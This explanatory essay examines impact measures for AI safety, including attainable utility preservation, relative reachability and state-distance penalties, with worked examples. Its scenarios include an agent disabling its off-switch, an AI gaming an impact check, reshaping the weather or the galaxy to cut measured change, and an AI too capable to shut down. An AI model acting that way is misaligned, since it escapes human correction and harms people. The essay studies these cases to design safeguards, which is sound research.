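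The theory describes people, so someone could accept it without knowing how to build a safe machine. Turner was more confident in the theory than in his method for applying it. At the end of his series of posts presenting both, he gave a 95% probability that attainable utility theory describes how people feel impacted, and 65% that some version of his penalty solves side-effect problems for AI systems below human level across an extremely wide class of real-world tasks.

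### Attainable utility preservation

If the theory is right, it would be natural to penalise changes in *people's* ability to get what they want. To calculate that, an AI would need a good model of human goals and abilities. In his 2018 post as TurnTrout, Turner uses the AI's own ability as a stand-in, which he thought led to more desirable behaviour anyway, though how closely the two abilities match is disputed. He called the method *attainable utility preservation*, or AUP. As he explained in an interview on AXRP (2021), designers still subtract a penalty from the task reward, but it is based on how much the agent changes what it can achieve.

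The penalty requires a set ℛ of *auxiliary goals*, meaning goals other than the agent's task. Krakovna and colleagues write the deviation measure as

*d*<sub>AU</sub>(*s*; *s*′) = (1/|ℛ|) · Σ<sub>r∈ℛ</sub> |*V*<sub>r</sub>(*s*′) − *V*<sub>r</sub>(*s*)|

where each auxiliary goal is a reward function *r*, and

*V*<sub>r</sub>(*s*) = max<sub>π</sub> 𝔼[*r*(*s*<sub>0</sub>) + γ*r*(*s*<sub>1</sub>) + γ<sup>2</sup>*r*(*s*<sub>2</sub>) + …]

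*V*<sub>r</sub>(*s*) is the most reward the agent could expect to collect, starting from *s*, if it pursued *r* instead of its task. The agent only has to estimate how well it could pursue these goals; it doesn't have to pursue them.

This measure handles the hundred vases better, provided that the designers pick suitable goals. Suppose they include one auxiliary goal for each vase, with an attainable value of 1 while the vase is intact and 0 once it has broken. The penalty for breaking *k* vases is then *k*/100, so the last vase counts as much as the first. The agent doesn't need a goal that refers to the arrangement of the whole room.

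### The definition over histories

Turner's original 2018 definition uses the agent's *history*, the sequence of everything the agent has done and observed, rather than states. A utility function *u* gives each history a value between 0 and 1. *Q*<sub>u</sub>(*ha*) is the highest value of *u* that the agent could expect over the next *m* steps if it took action *a* after the history *h*. To calculate it, the agent considers each observation that might follow, picks its best response to each, and repeats this for the remaining steps. If somebody switches the agent off, its observations stop, and Turner sets the value of every utility function to 0.

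The penalty for an action is

Penalty = Σ<sub>u∈𝒰</sub> 2<sup>−ℓ(u)</sup> · |𝔼[*Q*<sub>u</sub>(*h*<sub>inaction</sub>)] − 𝔼[*Q*<sub>u</sub>(*h*<sub>action</sub>)]|

Here 𝒰 contains every utility function a computer could calculate, and ℓ(*u*) is the length in bits of a program that calculates *u*. Each additional bit halves a function's weight, so a function whose program is ten bits longer than another's counts for about a thousandth as much. The weights keep the infinite sum finite, and the penalty for any single action lies between 0 and 1.

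The formula compares two histories that differ by one action. Suppose the agent plans to open a door, walk across the room and sit down. For opening the door, it compares doing nothing for three steps with opening the door and then doing nothing for two. For walking, it compares opening the door and then doing nothing for two steps with opening the door, walking, and then doing nothing for one. It measures its abilities only at the end of each sequence, so that some delayed effects have time to appear.

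Designers also have to decide how heavily to weigh the penalty. Armstrong and Levinstein had worried that an AI might go straight from useless to dangerous as its designers lowered the weight. Turner's answer was to measure impact in units of some tiny reference action, such as using a little energy to make one paper clip. The agent's score becomes

*u*<sub>A</sub> − Σ Penalty / (*N* · ImpactUnit)

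where *u*<sub>A</sub> is the task, the sum runs over the actions in the plan, and *N* is the number of units the designers allow. Since *u*<sub>A</sub> can never exceed 1 and doing nothing has no penalty, an agent that maximises this score will never choose an action whose scaled penalty is above 1. The designers start with a small *N* and raise it until the agent does something useful. Turner admitted that they couldn't know in advance which new plans the next increase would allow.

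Turner also proved that if an action changes how well the agent could achieve its own goal, compared with doing nothing, it also changes how well the agent could achieve at least one other goal. He called this theorem "No free attainable utility". In his proof, an action that makes the agent's goal more attainable must raise the probability of some observation that scores highly under that goal. Any other goal under which that observation scores highly then becomes more attainable too. A commenter on his post objected that the action might also make a bad observation more likely, which could cancel the gain.

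The commenter's replacement proof is simpler. It uses a goal that assigns 1 to any history in which the agent takes the action at this point, and 0 to any history in which it does nothing. The best attainable value is then 1 after the action and 0 otherwise, which proves the theorem. But the theorem establishes little, because the same argument works for any action, even waving an arm. The proof also doesn't show how large the penalty is, and the goal it uses might need a long program and have negligible weight. An agent with a short list of auxiliary goals gets no guarantee, because the affected goal may not be on the list. Turner himself wrote that the theorem isn't enough to show that AUP meaningfully penalises every action with a large impact.

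### Paint and a closet

Turner illustrated the calculation with an agent in a small grid. To the agent's right is a bucket of paint, which will colour the next square if the agent knocks it over. Below the agent is a closet with a one-way door. The agent can knock over the paint, enter the closet, or do nothing. Its task is to get the square painted, and it measures its abilities over four equally weighted goals: having the square painted, having it unpainted, being in the closet, and being outside it.

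At the start, the agent can achieve any one of the four goals. After it knocks over the paint, it can no longer have an unpainted square, but it can still achieve the other three, so the penalty is 1/4. If it enters the closet instead, it can't get out or reach the paint, so it loses two goals and the penalty is 1/2.

Turner sets the impact unit to 0.5 and allows one unit, so the scaled penalties are 1/2 for painting and 1 for entering the closet. Painting completes the task, so its final score is 1 − 1/2 = 1/2. Entering the closet achieves nothing and scores 0 − 1 = −1. Doing nothing scores 0. Painting scores highest, so the agent knocks over the paint and then stays where it is.

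The example is small enough to work out by other measures too. Suppose the state representation records only whether the square has paint on it and whether the agent is in the closet. At the start, the agent can reach all four possible states.

| Action | Variables changed | States put out of reach | Goals put out of reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 of 2 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| Knock over the paint | 1 of 2 | 2 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
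| Enter the closet | 1 of 2 | 3 of 4 | 2 of 4 |

Counting changed variables gives the two actions the same score, although the closet leaves the agent stuck for good. The closet scores worse under both relative reachability and attainable utility, but by different amounts, because Turner's list has goals about the paint and goals about the closet but none about combinations of the two. A different list would change the numbers.

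### When the two measures coincide

The similarity in the table is not an accident. Krakovna and colleagues show that relative reachability and attainable utility belong to one family, which they call *value-difference measures*:

*d*<sub>VD</sub>(*s*; *s*′) = Σ<sub>x</sub> *w*<sub>x</sub> · *f*(*V*<sub>x</sub>(*s*′) − *V*<sub>x</sub>(*s*))

Each *x* is something the designers treat as a source of value, *V*<sub>x</sub>(*s*) is how much of that value is available from *s*, *w*<sub>x</sub> is a weight, and *f* determines which differences count. For relative reachability, each *x* is a state, *V*<sub>x</sub>(*s*) is how easily the agent can reach it, and *f* counts only losses. For attainable utility, each *x* is a reward function, *V*<sub>x</sub>(*s*) is the best reward the agent could get, and *f* counts both losses and gains.

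Attainable utility gives the same values as relative reachability if the designers use one auxiliary goal per state, with a reward of 1 in that state and 0 in all others, and the agent can collect the reward only once per run. The best policy for each goal is then to reach the rewarded state as quickly as possible, which earns γ<sup>N</sup> after *N* steps. The expected value of γ<sup>N</sup> under that policy is *R*(*x*; *y*), provided both measures use the same discount factor. If the agent could stay in the state and collect 1 at every step, *V*<sub>r</sub> would be larger than the reachability. Even when the values are equal, the penalties match only if both measures use the same function *f*.

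Designers can choose *f* separately, so they could count gains in relative reachability or ignore them in attainable utility. When a commenter asked Turner why accidentally helping a goal should be as bad as accidentally hurting it, he answered that some resources, such as money, energy and not being switched off, are useful for almost any goal. An agent that suddenly becomes better able to achieve many unrelated goals has probably gained power, which is what he most wanted to prevent.

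Another of his examples shows why it matters whether *f* counts gains. An agent stands in a row of three squares and has an auxiliary goal for being in each one. It puts the chance that a person is about to switch it off at 95%, and once off it could achieve nothing. Disabling the off-switch would raise the attainable value of each goal from 0 to 1 in those 95% of cases. The penalty is therefore 0.95, or 1.9 after dividing by an impact unit of 0.5, so the agent leaves the switch alone. If *f* ignored gains, disabling the switch would have no penalty.

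But Krakovna and colleagues warn that counting gains can make it harder for the agent to bring about desirable changes. A commenter on TurnTrout's post adds that the button in this example could be a supervisor's signal, which the agent should respect, or an obstacle, which it should remove. The penalty is the same in both cases, so the agent would need more information about where the button came from to tell them apart.

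### What Turner claimed for the method

In the 2018 post, Turner claimed that AUP met his list of desiderata. He used a tick for anything from "probably true" to "provably true", so a tick doesn't always mean a proof. He was most pleased that AUP needed no notion of human preferences and no particular ontology or environment.

Turner's argument that the method is value-agnostic begins with the set 𝒰, which contains every computable goal and gives human goals no special status. If an event would matter a great deal to almost any agent, the reason can't depend on complicated facts about what humans want, so it should be fairly simple. The event will then affect many goals with short programs, which have the largest weights. Turner therefore expected a large penalty for such events, though his argument was informal. For practical systems, he conjectured that a handful of loosely relevant goals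 would be enough. An agent on a factory floor might move around carefully if its auxiliary goals involved cleaning and stacking pallets, even though nobody had listed the things it mustn't break.

The claim to be representation-agnostic rests on the formula's use of histories instead of a list of objects, a table of variables or a distance between states. If the agent stops believing in atoms, it can still estimate how well it could achieve each goal, because the goals refer only to what it does and observes. This would be a clear advantage over relative reachability if it held for versions that somebody could build. But the weights depend on the length of a program, which depends on the programming language. A practical version also needs a finite list of goals, which somebody has to write in some vocabulary.

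Turner later found a mathematical reason to think that abilities are as good a starting point as states. He considered environments with finitely many states, in which each action always leads to the same result. If you know the attainable value of every reward function from each state, you can work out which states lead to which, though not what the states are called. Conversely, a map of the states is enough to calculate all the attainable values, so the two descriptions contain the same information. This holds only for the complete set of attainable values, though, and a penalty over a few auxiliary goals uses a small part of it.

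A more damaging comment on the 2018 post was that AUP might not let an agent do anything useful. The commenter noted that a constant penalty of 1.01 on every action would satisfy nearly everything on Turner's list, since an agent that never acts is safe and needs no information about human values. The commenter thought it hard for any measure to be objective, prevent every catastrophe and still let the AI do some useful work. Turner's procedure of raising *N* gradually is meant to find a level that meets all three conditions, but the 2018 proofs don't guarantee that one exists.

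The proofs also assume an agent that maximises the penalised score. Turner has since warned readers of his older posts that a reward function doesn't give an AI its goals in this way. He now thinks of rewards as adjusting the system during training, so a result about what a perfect maximiser would never do may not apply to a trained system.

In a later comment, TurnTrout wrote that the post hadn't communicated the key insights well, and he restated the argument in terms of power. He reasoned that unless an agent has an actively malicious goal, it has an incentive to hurt people only when this makes it better able to achieve its own goal. Penalizing the agent for becoming more able to achieve that goal might therefore remove the incentive without any information about human values. His thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), presents AUP as a way to build agents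 with limited impact while the larger problem of aligning them with human interests remains unsolved.

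## Do state differences track the changes that matter?

State distance and attainable utility usually give similar results for broken vases, but Turner's case against state distance rests on events where they differ. In *World State is the Wrong Abstraction for Impact* (TurnTrout, 2019), he argues that people who wonder why some things feel like a big deal, himself included, tend to answer the easier question of how different two states of the world are. If the two questions differ, state distance should overrate some large changes that matter to nobody and underrate some small ones that matter a great deal.

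### Large changes that don't matter and small ones that do

Turner's example of a large change is a jumbling of stars that nobody will ever be able to reach. It would move far more matter than any event in human history, yet it would have no effect on what anyone can do. Kaj Sotala gives a smaller example in the comments on the post. Someone who wants to spend a pile of money is in much the same position whether it is fifty steps in front of them or fifty steps behind. If the money is on the moon, they can't spend it, and moving it to Alpha Centauri, more than four light years away, makes no further difference.

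Trivial changes are also everywhere in ordinary life. Krakovna put heat, convection currents and the positions of air molecules at the top of a list of concerns about impact measures because she expects such things to dominate any real-world measurement.

A small change in the world's state can also have a large impact. Turner gives several counterexamples to the rule that impact is a change in what objects are, including losing your keys, being locked in a room, failing a critical exam, going blind, and swallowing a pill that makes you think murder is acceptable. Lost keys are still keys, and may be only a few metres from where their owner thinks they are. A failed exam script differs physically from a passing one only in the marks on the paper. The pill alters connections in one brain, and the person who took it may look and move exactly as before.

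Measuring state distance later, after these small changes have grown, would not separate the important changes from the trivial ones. Ten years later, the student who failed may live in a different town, and the person who took the pill may have killed somebody. But by then the air that the examiner disturbed on her way into the hall will also have changed the weather, so the worlds would differ enormously even if the student had passed.

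Daniel Filan, who hosts AXRP, had a different complaint about Turner's method. He thought that a theory of low-impact AI should start from situations in which an AI might do harm and generalise from those, instead of analysing the English word "impact". Turner replied that he had chosen his order mostly to make the explanation clearer, and that discussing test cases too early leads people to mix up separate concerns. Filan's complaint limits what the list of small disasters can prove, because a penalty that ignores failed exams might still prevent a catastrophe. The pill example is harder to dismiss, because an AI that could alter people's morals while disturbing little else could gain power while incurring little penalty.

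Even among changes that people care about, the size of a change is a poor guide to whether they would object to it. Arbital compares a cure for cancer with the shutdown of a nuclear power plant. The cure will reduce hospital incomes and raise the world's population, which the people who asked for it presumably accept. A release of radioactivity during the shutdown might alter far fewer variables, but it is the side effect the plant's operators wanted to avoid.

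### The rotated shell and the yellow wall

Turner devised two test cases to show where attainable utility and relative reachability disagree. In the first, choice A rotates a large, permanently unreachable shell of the observable universe by 180 degrees. Choice B ruins the planet, except for whatever you personally need to survive.

A distance that counts displaced matter ranks A far above B. So does relative reachability, Krakovna and colleagues' measure of lost access to states. If you had done nothing, the shell would be in its original position in every state you could reach. After A, it is rotated in every state you can reach. You have therefore lost access to all the states that doing nothing would have left open, which is the largest loss an action can cause. Attainable utility ranks B higher, because you could never have done anything with the shell but could have done a great deal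 with the planet.

Nobody can rotate part of the universe, so Turner added a physically realistic case. You are in a room, and you have ordinary values and a modest discount factor. Choice A paints part of a wall yellow. You know of no way to remove the paint soon enough to matter, and if you don't paint the wall now, you never can. Choice B ravages the environment around you, and you can take it at any time.

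A small version of the problem shows how relative reachability gets this wrong. Suppose the state representation records only whether the wall is white or yellow and whether the surroundings are intact or ravaged, which gives four states. Suppose also that γ<sub>r</sub> is 1, so delay makes no difference.

| Choice | States you can still reach | Lost, compared with doing nothing | Relative reachability penalty |
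|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | White and intact; white and ravaged | None | 0 |
| A: paint the wall | Yellow and intact; yellow and ravaged | White and intact; white and ravaged | 1/2 |
| B: ravage the surroundings | White and ravaged | White and intact | 1/4 |

The penalty for painting the wall is twice the penalty for ravaging the surroundings. A more detailed description of the room wouldn't reverse this order, however many arrangements of furniture it distinguished. Painting the wall cuts off every state that doing nothing would have left open. Ravaging the surroundings cuts off only the states in which they are intact, because the ravaged states, which doing nothing would also have left open, can still be reached.

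Plain state distance does better here. With two variables, A and B tie, and with a finer description, B changes more than A. The wall example is therefore evidence only against relative reachability, while the shell example is evidence against both measures. Both share the weakness of counting a detail of the state in full even if nobody has any use for it. To reach a state, an agent has to reproduce every detail the representation records, including the colour of the wall and the position of the shell.

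Turner adds that attainable utility can assign a low penalty to painting the wall without any information about human values. Suppose the auxiliary goals reward random combinations of pixels in what the agent sees, such as the most blue possible. A yellow patch barely affects how well the agent can achieve any of them, since it can look at another part of the room. But this doesn't establish a high penalty for ravaging the room, because a wrecked room may also contain plenty of blue.

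A commenter replied that relative reachability could gain the same advantage if it compared selected features of the state instead of whole states. The variant that gives partial credit for reaching a similar state can also correct the result. Suppose the two wall colours are 0.1 apart and intact surroundings are 3 away from ravaged ones. The credit is then *e*<sup>−0.1</sup>, or about 0.90, for a state that differs from the target only in paint, and *e*<sup>−3</sup>, or about 0.05, for one that differs only in devastation. If we add the distances when both differ and count the best credit the agent can get for each of the four states, the penalty falls to about 0.05 for painting and is about 0.45 for ravaging. The order is right only because someone decided beforehand that paint counts for 0.1 and devastation for 3. Fixing the shell example the same way would require a distance on which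 a large part of the universe counts for less than one planet.

### When every action gets the same penalty

One might hope that irrelevant change is only noise, and that the important changes would still tip the balance. But a penalty affects behaviour only through differences between actions. Arbital observes that even a twitch of the thumb sends out tiny gravitational ripples that eventually act on atoms at the other side of the galaxy. If the measure counts how many things an action affects at all, every action affects everything within its reach and gets the same maximal score. Call that score *c*. For any two actions *a* and *b*, the difference in the agent's penalised reward is

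[*r*(*a*) − β*c*] − [*r*(*b*) − β*c*]

= *r*(*a*) − *r*(*b*)

The penalty cancels for any value of β, so the agent prefers *a* to *b* exactly when it would with no penalty.

Doing nothing may be an exception, because with an inaction baseline its penalty is zero. The designers can then make the agent passive by raising β, but they can't make it careful. Take the robot that earns 1 point for crossing the room, or 0.98 if it walks round the vase, and suppose again that the broken vase adds 0.1 to the measured impact. Now let any crossing also disturb the air by an amount *c*. The robot's three options are worth

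- 0.98 − β*c* if it walks round the vase,
- 1 − β(*c* + 0.1) if it breaks the vase,
- 0 if it stands still.

Walking around the vase beats breaking it only when β is above 0.2, and beats standing still only when β is below 0.98/*c*. Both can hold only if *c* is less than 4.9. So if the disturbed air counts for more than 49 times as much as the vase, no value of β makes the robot cross the room without breaking the vase. If the state description included every particle, the ratio would be far higher.

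The designers could try to subtract the background, but it varies slightly between actions, so they would have to know it for each one to within a fraction of the vase's 0.1. A robot that takes a detour, for example, pushes more air. If *c* is 10 for the direct route and the detour disturbs 2 per cent more air, the detour adds 0.2 to the measured impact. That is twice what breaking the vase adds, so the penalty would favour breaking it.

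Chaotic systems such as the weather also make penalties nearly equal, because small disturbances soon grow into large ones. If any act will rearrange the atmosphere, Arbital notes, the penalty gives an AI no reason to refrain from steering a hurricane or destroying a target with lightning. Testing may not reveal this failure. A weak system with a simple model of cause and effect will believe that most of its actions leave most things unchanged, so the penalty will distinguish between them and the system will look careful. If it later learns that all its actions affect everything, the penalty will no longer affect its choices. By then, Arbital warns, the system might be too intelligent for anyone to shut down.

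An agent that can reduce the total causes a different problem, because the penalty rewards it for preventing changes that don't matter. In one of Arbital's examples, an AI spreads across the galaxies to keep everything outside human bodies as close as possible to the state it would have been in without the AI. In another, it builds a weather-control system so that its later actions won't disturb the weather again. Suppose that a useful job disturbs people's homes by 1 unit and the atmosphere by 1,000. A machine that cancels the atmospheric disturbance but disturbs people's homes by another 10 units would reduce the total from 1,001 to 11. The agent would build it, even though the people would be worse off.

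In a discussion of defining impact as the amount of change in the world, one commenter suggested that the plan with the least change is probably to kill all humans and then shut down, since living people would go on changing things. This objection works if the measure compares the future with the present. But if the baseline is a future in which people go on living as they would have, killing them is an enormous change. The machine that stills the atmosphere rates as low-impact even against that baseline.

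### Leaving out or discounting the trivia

Armstrong and Levinstein coarse-grain the world, and no defender of state distance proposes comparing it particle by particle. But it is hard to find the right level of detail without consulting anyone's values. Naiff and Goel argue against keeping only large objects, such as animals, mountains, planets and galaxies, using an example from Armstrong's later work. In the example, an AI realises that its actions have pushed the Earth very slightly off balance, and it can estimate the significant deviations this will cause in the planets' orbits within a billion years. Killing every human being is a trivial change compared with displacing that much mass. Naiff and Goel conclude that somebody has to specify which part of the world is relevant to people.

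The orbits are less of a problem for Armstrong and Levinstein's formula, which ignores how far anything has moved. But designers who use it still have to decide how many of the billions of variables to use for planets and how many for people. Coarse-graining also makes the opposite error more likely, because a description crude enough to leave out the air molecules will easily leave out the brain connections that Turner's pill would alter.

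Ricardo Meneghin argues in the comments on *World State is the Wrong Abstraction for Impact* that designers may not have to choose the level of detail, because the agent will do it for them. He asks how anyone knows that jumbling the stars is a huge change, since only an infinitely powerful computer could compare two full descriptions of the universe. Real agents work with an internal representation, and a useful agent's representation won't give any weight to the air it displaces. If humans matter so much to the agent's plans that it might need to kill them, its representation must give them a lot of weight. Designers could then get a usable impact measure from differences in that representation.

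Meneghin is right that a working agent will ignore most trivia, but it decides what to keep by what helps with its own goals. A robot that only has to deliver a box has no use for the difference between a vase and a pile of shards, except to steer round them. This indifference was the reason for wanting an impact measure. An AI that sees people as possible obstacles will keep track of whether they can interfere with it, but needn't keep track of whether they are happy or in pain. It could also kill people who play no part in its plans, as a by-product of something else.

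*Weighting* is more direct. The designers multiply each change by a number for how much it matters and add up the results:

*d* = Σ<sub>i</sub> *w*<sub>i</sub> · |change in variable *i*|

This formula could rank all of Turner's examples correctly if it gave zero weight to inaccessible stars and air molecules, and large weights to human lives and to the moral convictions of anyone offered a pill. But the weights would then describe what people care about. A commenter called riceissa had defended state-based measures because they seem easier to calculate than attainable utility, which would require the AI to understand human values in detail. A weighted distance loses much of that advantage.

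How much it gives up depends on how accurate the weights have to be. Naiff and Goel think they can be fairly rough. The measure has to be accurate for low-impact actions, because the agent is supposed to stay among them. For a disaster, it only has to be large enough to steer the agent away, whether the right number is a thousand or a million. They suggest taking a model that already understands the world and fine-tuning it on people's ratings of how much impact various outcomes have. They also warn that the model might learn to manipulate this check and exploit its mistakes.

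Krakovna has pointed to RLSP, a method that infers preferences from the agent's starting state without asking people anything. An intact vase in a busy room, for example, suggests that people have been taking care not to knock it over. She also told AXRP that keeping a separate term for low impact could make the reward easier to interpret than a single learned reward, even if the weights come from human preferences. These are good reasons to think that weighting is easier than learning all of human values. But the measure still isn't value-agnostic, because human ratings and an intact vase are both evidence about what people want.

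### Limiting what the agent perceives or predicts

Another way to exclude air molecules from the measure is to build an agent that can't perceive them. Rooms that differ only in the arrangement of their air would then look the same to it, as they do to us. The designers wouldn't have to list the important variables, because the choice of sensors would determine which ones count. Krakovna considers this fix but notes that people can't easily perceive a poisonous gas either. An agent with human senses might fill a room with it and record no change. If the designers add a gas detector, they have decided that this gas matters and that ordinary air currents don't. The choice of sensors then depends on human values as much as the choice of weights did, though less visibly. Limiting perception also makes the agent worse at its job, since a good maintenance robot should detect a gas leak before it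 harms anyone.

Twenty billion questions counts only *predictable* change, which requires fewer value judgments and resembles how people assign responsibility. Krakovna remarks that someone who walks into a busy street and gets hit by a car will seem responsible, because the accident was easy to predict, while someone hit by a falling brick will not.

Arbital objects that this may confuse what the AI knows with what it does, and asks whether an AI could release poison so long as it didn't know who would be hurt. The answer depends on which variables the measure includes. Suppose a poison will kill a thousand people in a city of a million, and nobody can tell which thousand. A measure that looks only at each resident's chance of dying finds that no chance has risen by more than about a thousandth. If the measure also includes the number of deaths in the city, it shows a rise of a thousand.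 Designers who didn't know that deaths were important could include every total they could think of, but the death toll would be among them only by luck.

Krakovna raises a related worry that an agent with no penalty for unpredictable effects may have a reason to cause them deliberately. She suggests the easiest remedy would be to limit how well the agent can model the effects of its actions, though this would obviously make it less useful. Counting only predictable effects also helps less as agents improve, because a better predictor will foresee more of the trivial consequences of its actions, and all of those will count. Armstrong and Levinstein note that the AI's limitations make their approach easier.

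A predictable change isn't necessarily important. A robot can predict that its motor will warm the room, and the AI in Armstrong's example can predict the orbits of the planets a billion years ahead. Counting only predictable changes excludes some of the chaotic ones but keeps the regular, unimportant ones.

Arbital also looks for a way to allow the wanted consequences of a task without judging which ones are good. A measure could exempt whatever usually follows from completing the task. For example, most ways of painting a car pink lead people to notice that it is pink, while very few fill the neighbourhood with self-replicating machines. But someone who asks an AI to shut down a nuclear plant wants it to err on the side of releasing less radioactivity than is typical, and only their dislike of radioactivity explains why they welcome a departure in that direction.

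### Where state distance may still serve

Turner holds that something must be physically different for an event to feel important, but that physical difference is not sufficient for impact. A distance over the complete physical state is therefore always above zero for an event that mattered. It is also above zero for anything else an agent might do, and every repair that removes trivial details from the description could also remove something important.

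This risk is smaller when the setting is narrow. In a warehouse, designers may be able to list nearly everything a robot could damage, including pallets, shelves, doors, other machines and workers. Choosing the list still involves value judgments, but the designers can make them in an afternoon with the warehouse manager, without a theory of human values. A weighted distance over such a list could well keep the robot from knocking things over, and it would be easy to calculate and check.

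The experiments that favour state distance took place in grid worlds that contain only what their designers put in. Griffin and colleagues tested their distance penalty in such worlds, and Turner tested his whitelisting. The worlds had no air whose changes could outweigh a broken vase, and no unlisted objects to harm. A real warehouse resembles them only while the robot affects nothing outside the list of things the measure tracks. If the robot leaks coolant onto the floor and coolant isn't on the list, the measured impact is zero until someone slips.

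## Does the size of a change depend on how the world is described?

Even if the warehouse manager lists everything the robot could disturb, the designers still have to turn the list into variables before they can measure a distance, and they can represent the same facts in many ways. If different representations give different distances, the measured impact of an act depends partly on the designers' choice of variables, which has nothing to do with the act.

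### A vase and ten shelves

A hypothetical room with a vase and ten shelves shows how much the results can differ. The bit *v* is 0 if the vase is intact and 1 if it is broken. The bits *d*<sub>1</sub> to *d*<sub>10</sub> are each 1 if the corresponding shelf is dusty and 0 if it is clean. The distance between two states is the number of bits that differ. If the robot breaks the vase, one bit changes, so the distance is 1. If it opens a window, the draught clears the dust from three shelves and drops dust on two others, so the distance is 5.

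Now replace each dust bit with

*e*<sub>i</sub> = *d*<sub>i</sub> XOR *v*

where XOR ("exclusive or") gives 1 if the two bits differ and 0 if they are the same. While the vase is intact, *e*<sub>i</sub> equals *d*<sub>i</sub>. Once it has broken, *e*<sub>i</sub> is the opposite of *d*<sub>i</sub>. The new description loses nothing, because anyone who knows *v* and *e*<sub>i</sub> can work out *d*<sub>i</sub> as *e*<sub>i</sub> XOR *v*. But breaking the vase now changes *v* and all ten of the other bits.

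| What the robot does | Distance using *v* and *d*<sub>i</sub> | Distance using *v* and *e*<sub>i</sub> |
|---|---|---|
| Breaks the vase | 1 | 11 |
| Opens the window | 5 | 5 |
| Does both | 6 | 6 |
| Breaks the vase and changes every shelf from dusty to clean or clean to dusty | 11 | 1 |

The vase ranks below the window in one description and above it in the other. The new description also gives the robot an incentive to move dust around on every shelf after it breaks the vase, because doing so reduces its measured impact from 11 to 1.

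For any two different changes to the room, we can choose a reversible way of mixing the bits with XOR that gives them whatever distances we like from 1 to 11, except that they can't both be 11. The only thing that stays the same across all these descriptions is whether anything changed.

No designer would choose *e*<sub>i</sub> on purpose, but ordinary descriptions can also give different sizes for the same change. Amodei and colleagues give the example of a spinning fan, which might count as a constant environment or a constantly changing one. A description that records only whether the fan is on stays the same from one second to the next, while one that records the angle of the blades keeps changing. Similarly, opening the window can score at most 1 if a single bit records whether the room is dusty, but it might score thousands if there is a bit for every square centimetre of shelf.

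When a program learns its own description of the world, there may be nobody to rule out the odd choices. Ricardo Meneghin hoped that a useful agent's own representation would closely match our sense of what matters. But a program can predict the room equally well from either set of bits, since it can convert one into the other. If its designers train it only to predict, they have no guarantee that distances in its representation will resemble the ones they had in mind.

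### Measures that survive the recoding

The twenty billion questions formula does better here than a count of changed bits. Armstrong and Levinstein use their variables only to sort worlds into cells, and both descriptions of the room produce the same 2,048 cells, so their penalty, the largest change in any cell's probability, is the same under both descriptions.

If everyone can predict the room exactly, though, this penalty is 1 for both the vase and the window. Without the AI, the room is certain to stay in its original cell, and after either act it is certain to be in some other cell.

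Armstrong's 2012 version, which adds up the changes in probability over all the cells, can get the ranking right if the dust is unpredictable. Suppose each shelf has an even chance of being dusty, independently of the others, and nobody knows which ones are. Opening the window changes five dust bits, but every arrangement of dust is as likely afterwards as before, so the penalty is 0. Breaking the vase moves all the probability into cells with a broken vase, so the penalty is 2, the maximum. These results hold in both descriptions. This is a success for a state-based measure, but it depends on the AI not knowing which shelves are dusty. An AI that could see the shelves would give both acts a penalty of 2.

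Reversible recoding is also only one way to change a description, and this penalty is invariant only under changes that keep the same cells.

Armstrong and Levinstein's proposal to compare the overall shapes of two probability distributions is more vulnerable to this problem. They acknowledge that means, variances and peaks depend on the *metric*, the rule for distances between worlds, and would ideally like these quantities to be very similar under a wide variety of natural metrics. In the room, they aren't similar. Suppose one plan gives the vase an even chance of breaking and another gives the window an even chance of opening. Two independent outcomes of the same plan will differ half the time. Using *v* and *d*<sub>i</sub>, the average distance between them is 0.5 for the vase plan and 2.5 for the window plan. Using *v* and *e*<sub>i</sub>, it is 5.5 for the vase plan and still 2.5 for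 the window plan. The window plan therefore leaves the future more spread out under the first description, and the vase plan does under the second.

Some comparisons of probability distributions need no metric. The standard one is Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how poorly one distribution approximates another by comparing the probabilities they assign to each possibility. Renaming the possibilities doesn't change it. But Armstrong and Levinstein point out that it is infinite when applied to complete worlds with and without the AI, because the worlds possible under one distribution are impossible under the other. They suggest that bounded measures of divergence may work, but don't show that any does.

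### Miller's argument about distance from the truth

Philosophers of science faced the same difficulty in the 1970s. They wanted to say that one false theory could be closer to the truth than another, so that science could progress through a series of false theories. One approach was to count the basic facts each theory got wrong. David Miller objected in 1974 that the count depends on which facts one treats as basic.

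The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains his argument with an example in which the weather is hot, rainy and windy. Theory A says it is cold, rainy and windy, which is one mistake. Theory B says it is cold, dry and windy, which is two, and theory C says it is cold, dry and still, which is three. The example then defines two new words. The weather is "minnesotan" if it is both hot and rainy or neither hot nor rainy, and "arizonan" if it is both hot and windy or neither hot nor windy. Together with "hot", these words can describe all the same weather as "hot", "rainy" and "windy".

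| | In terms of hot, rainy, windy | Mistakes | In terms of hot, minnesotan, arizonan | Mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | yes, yes, yes | 0 | yes, yes, yes | 0 |
| Theory A | no, yes, yes | 1 | no, no, no | 3 |
| Theory B | no, no, yes | 2 | no, yes, no | 2 |
| Theory C | no, no, no | 3 | no, yes, yes | 1 |

A is closest to the truth in the first language and furthest from it in the second. In the vase-and-dust example, the vase plays the role of heat. Breaking it affects all the new dust bits, just as a theory's mistake about heat affects the other two words in the new language.

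Logic alone doesn't determine which words are basic, because the definitions are symmetrical. We define "minnesotan" in terms of "hot" and "rainy", but someone who grew up with the new words could define "rainy" as "hot if and only if minnesotan". "Rainy" would then look like an artificial compound to them, just as "minnesotan" does to us.

The main reply is that some predicates are more natural than others and "carve reality at the joints". On this view, hot, rainy and windy correspond to real properties, while minnesotan and arizonan don't. The philosopher David Armstrong (not the Stuart Armstrong of twenty billion questions) thought we would learn from developed science which properties are real. The best candidates would then come from fundamental physics.

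One objection to this reply is that we might never know which properties to count. Suppose we learn only that it is raining. If rain is a basic property, A must be closer to the truth than B, because the two differ only about rain. If being minnesotan and being arizonan are the basic properties, B could still be closer. The encyclopedia's answer is that we might find evidence about which properties are real, for instance by examining which ones enter into genuine causal relations. We could then weight the possible distances by how likely each set of properties is to be the real one.

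The ordinary description of the room does seem to fit cause and effect better. A draught can move dust from one shelf to another, and an observer can watch it happen. But all ten values of *e*<sub>i</sub> change the instant the vase breaks, although nothing has happened on any of the shelves. This is a good reason to reject *e*<sub>i</sub>, and it doesn't refer to what anybody wants.

The ordinary description ranks opening the window as a bigger change than breaking the vase, while the artificial one happens to get the order right. So naturalness can help designers choose a description without making the measure better at tracking what matters. If fundamental physics determines which properties are natural, designers also have to go back to comparing particles.

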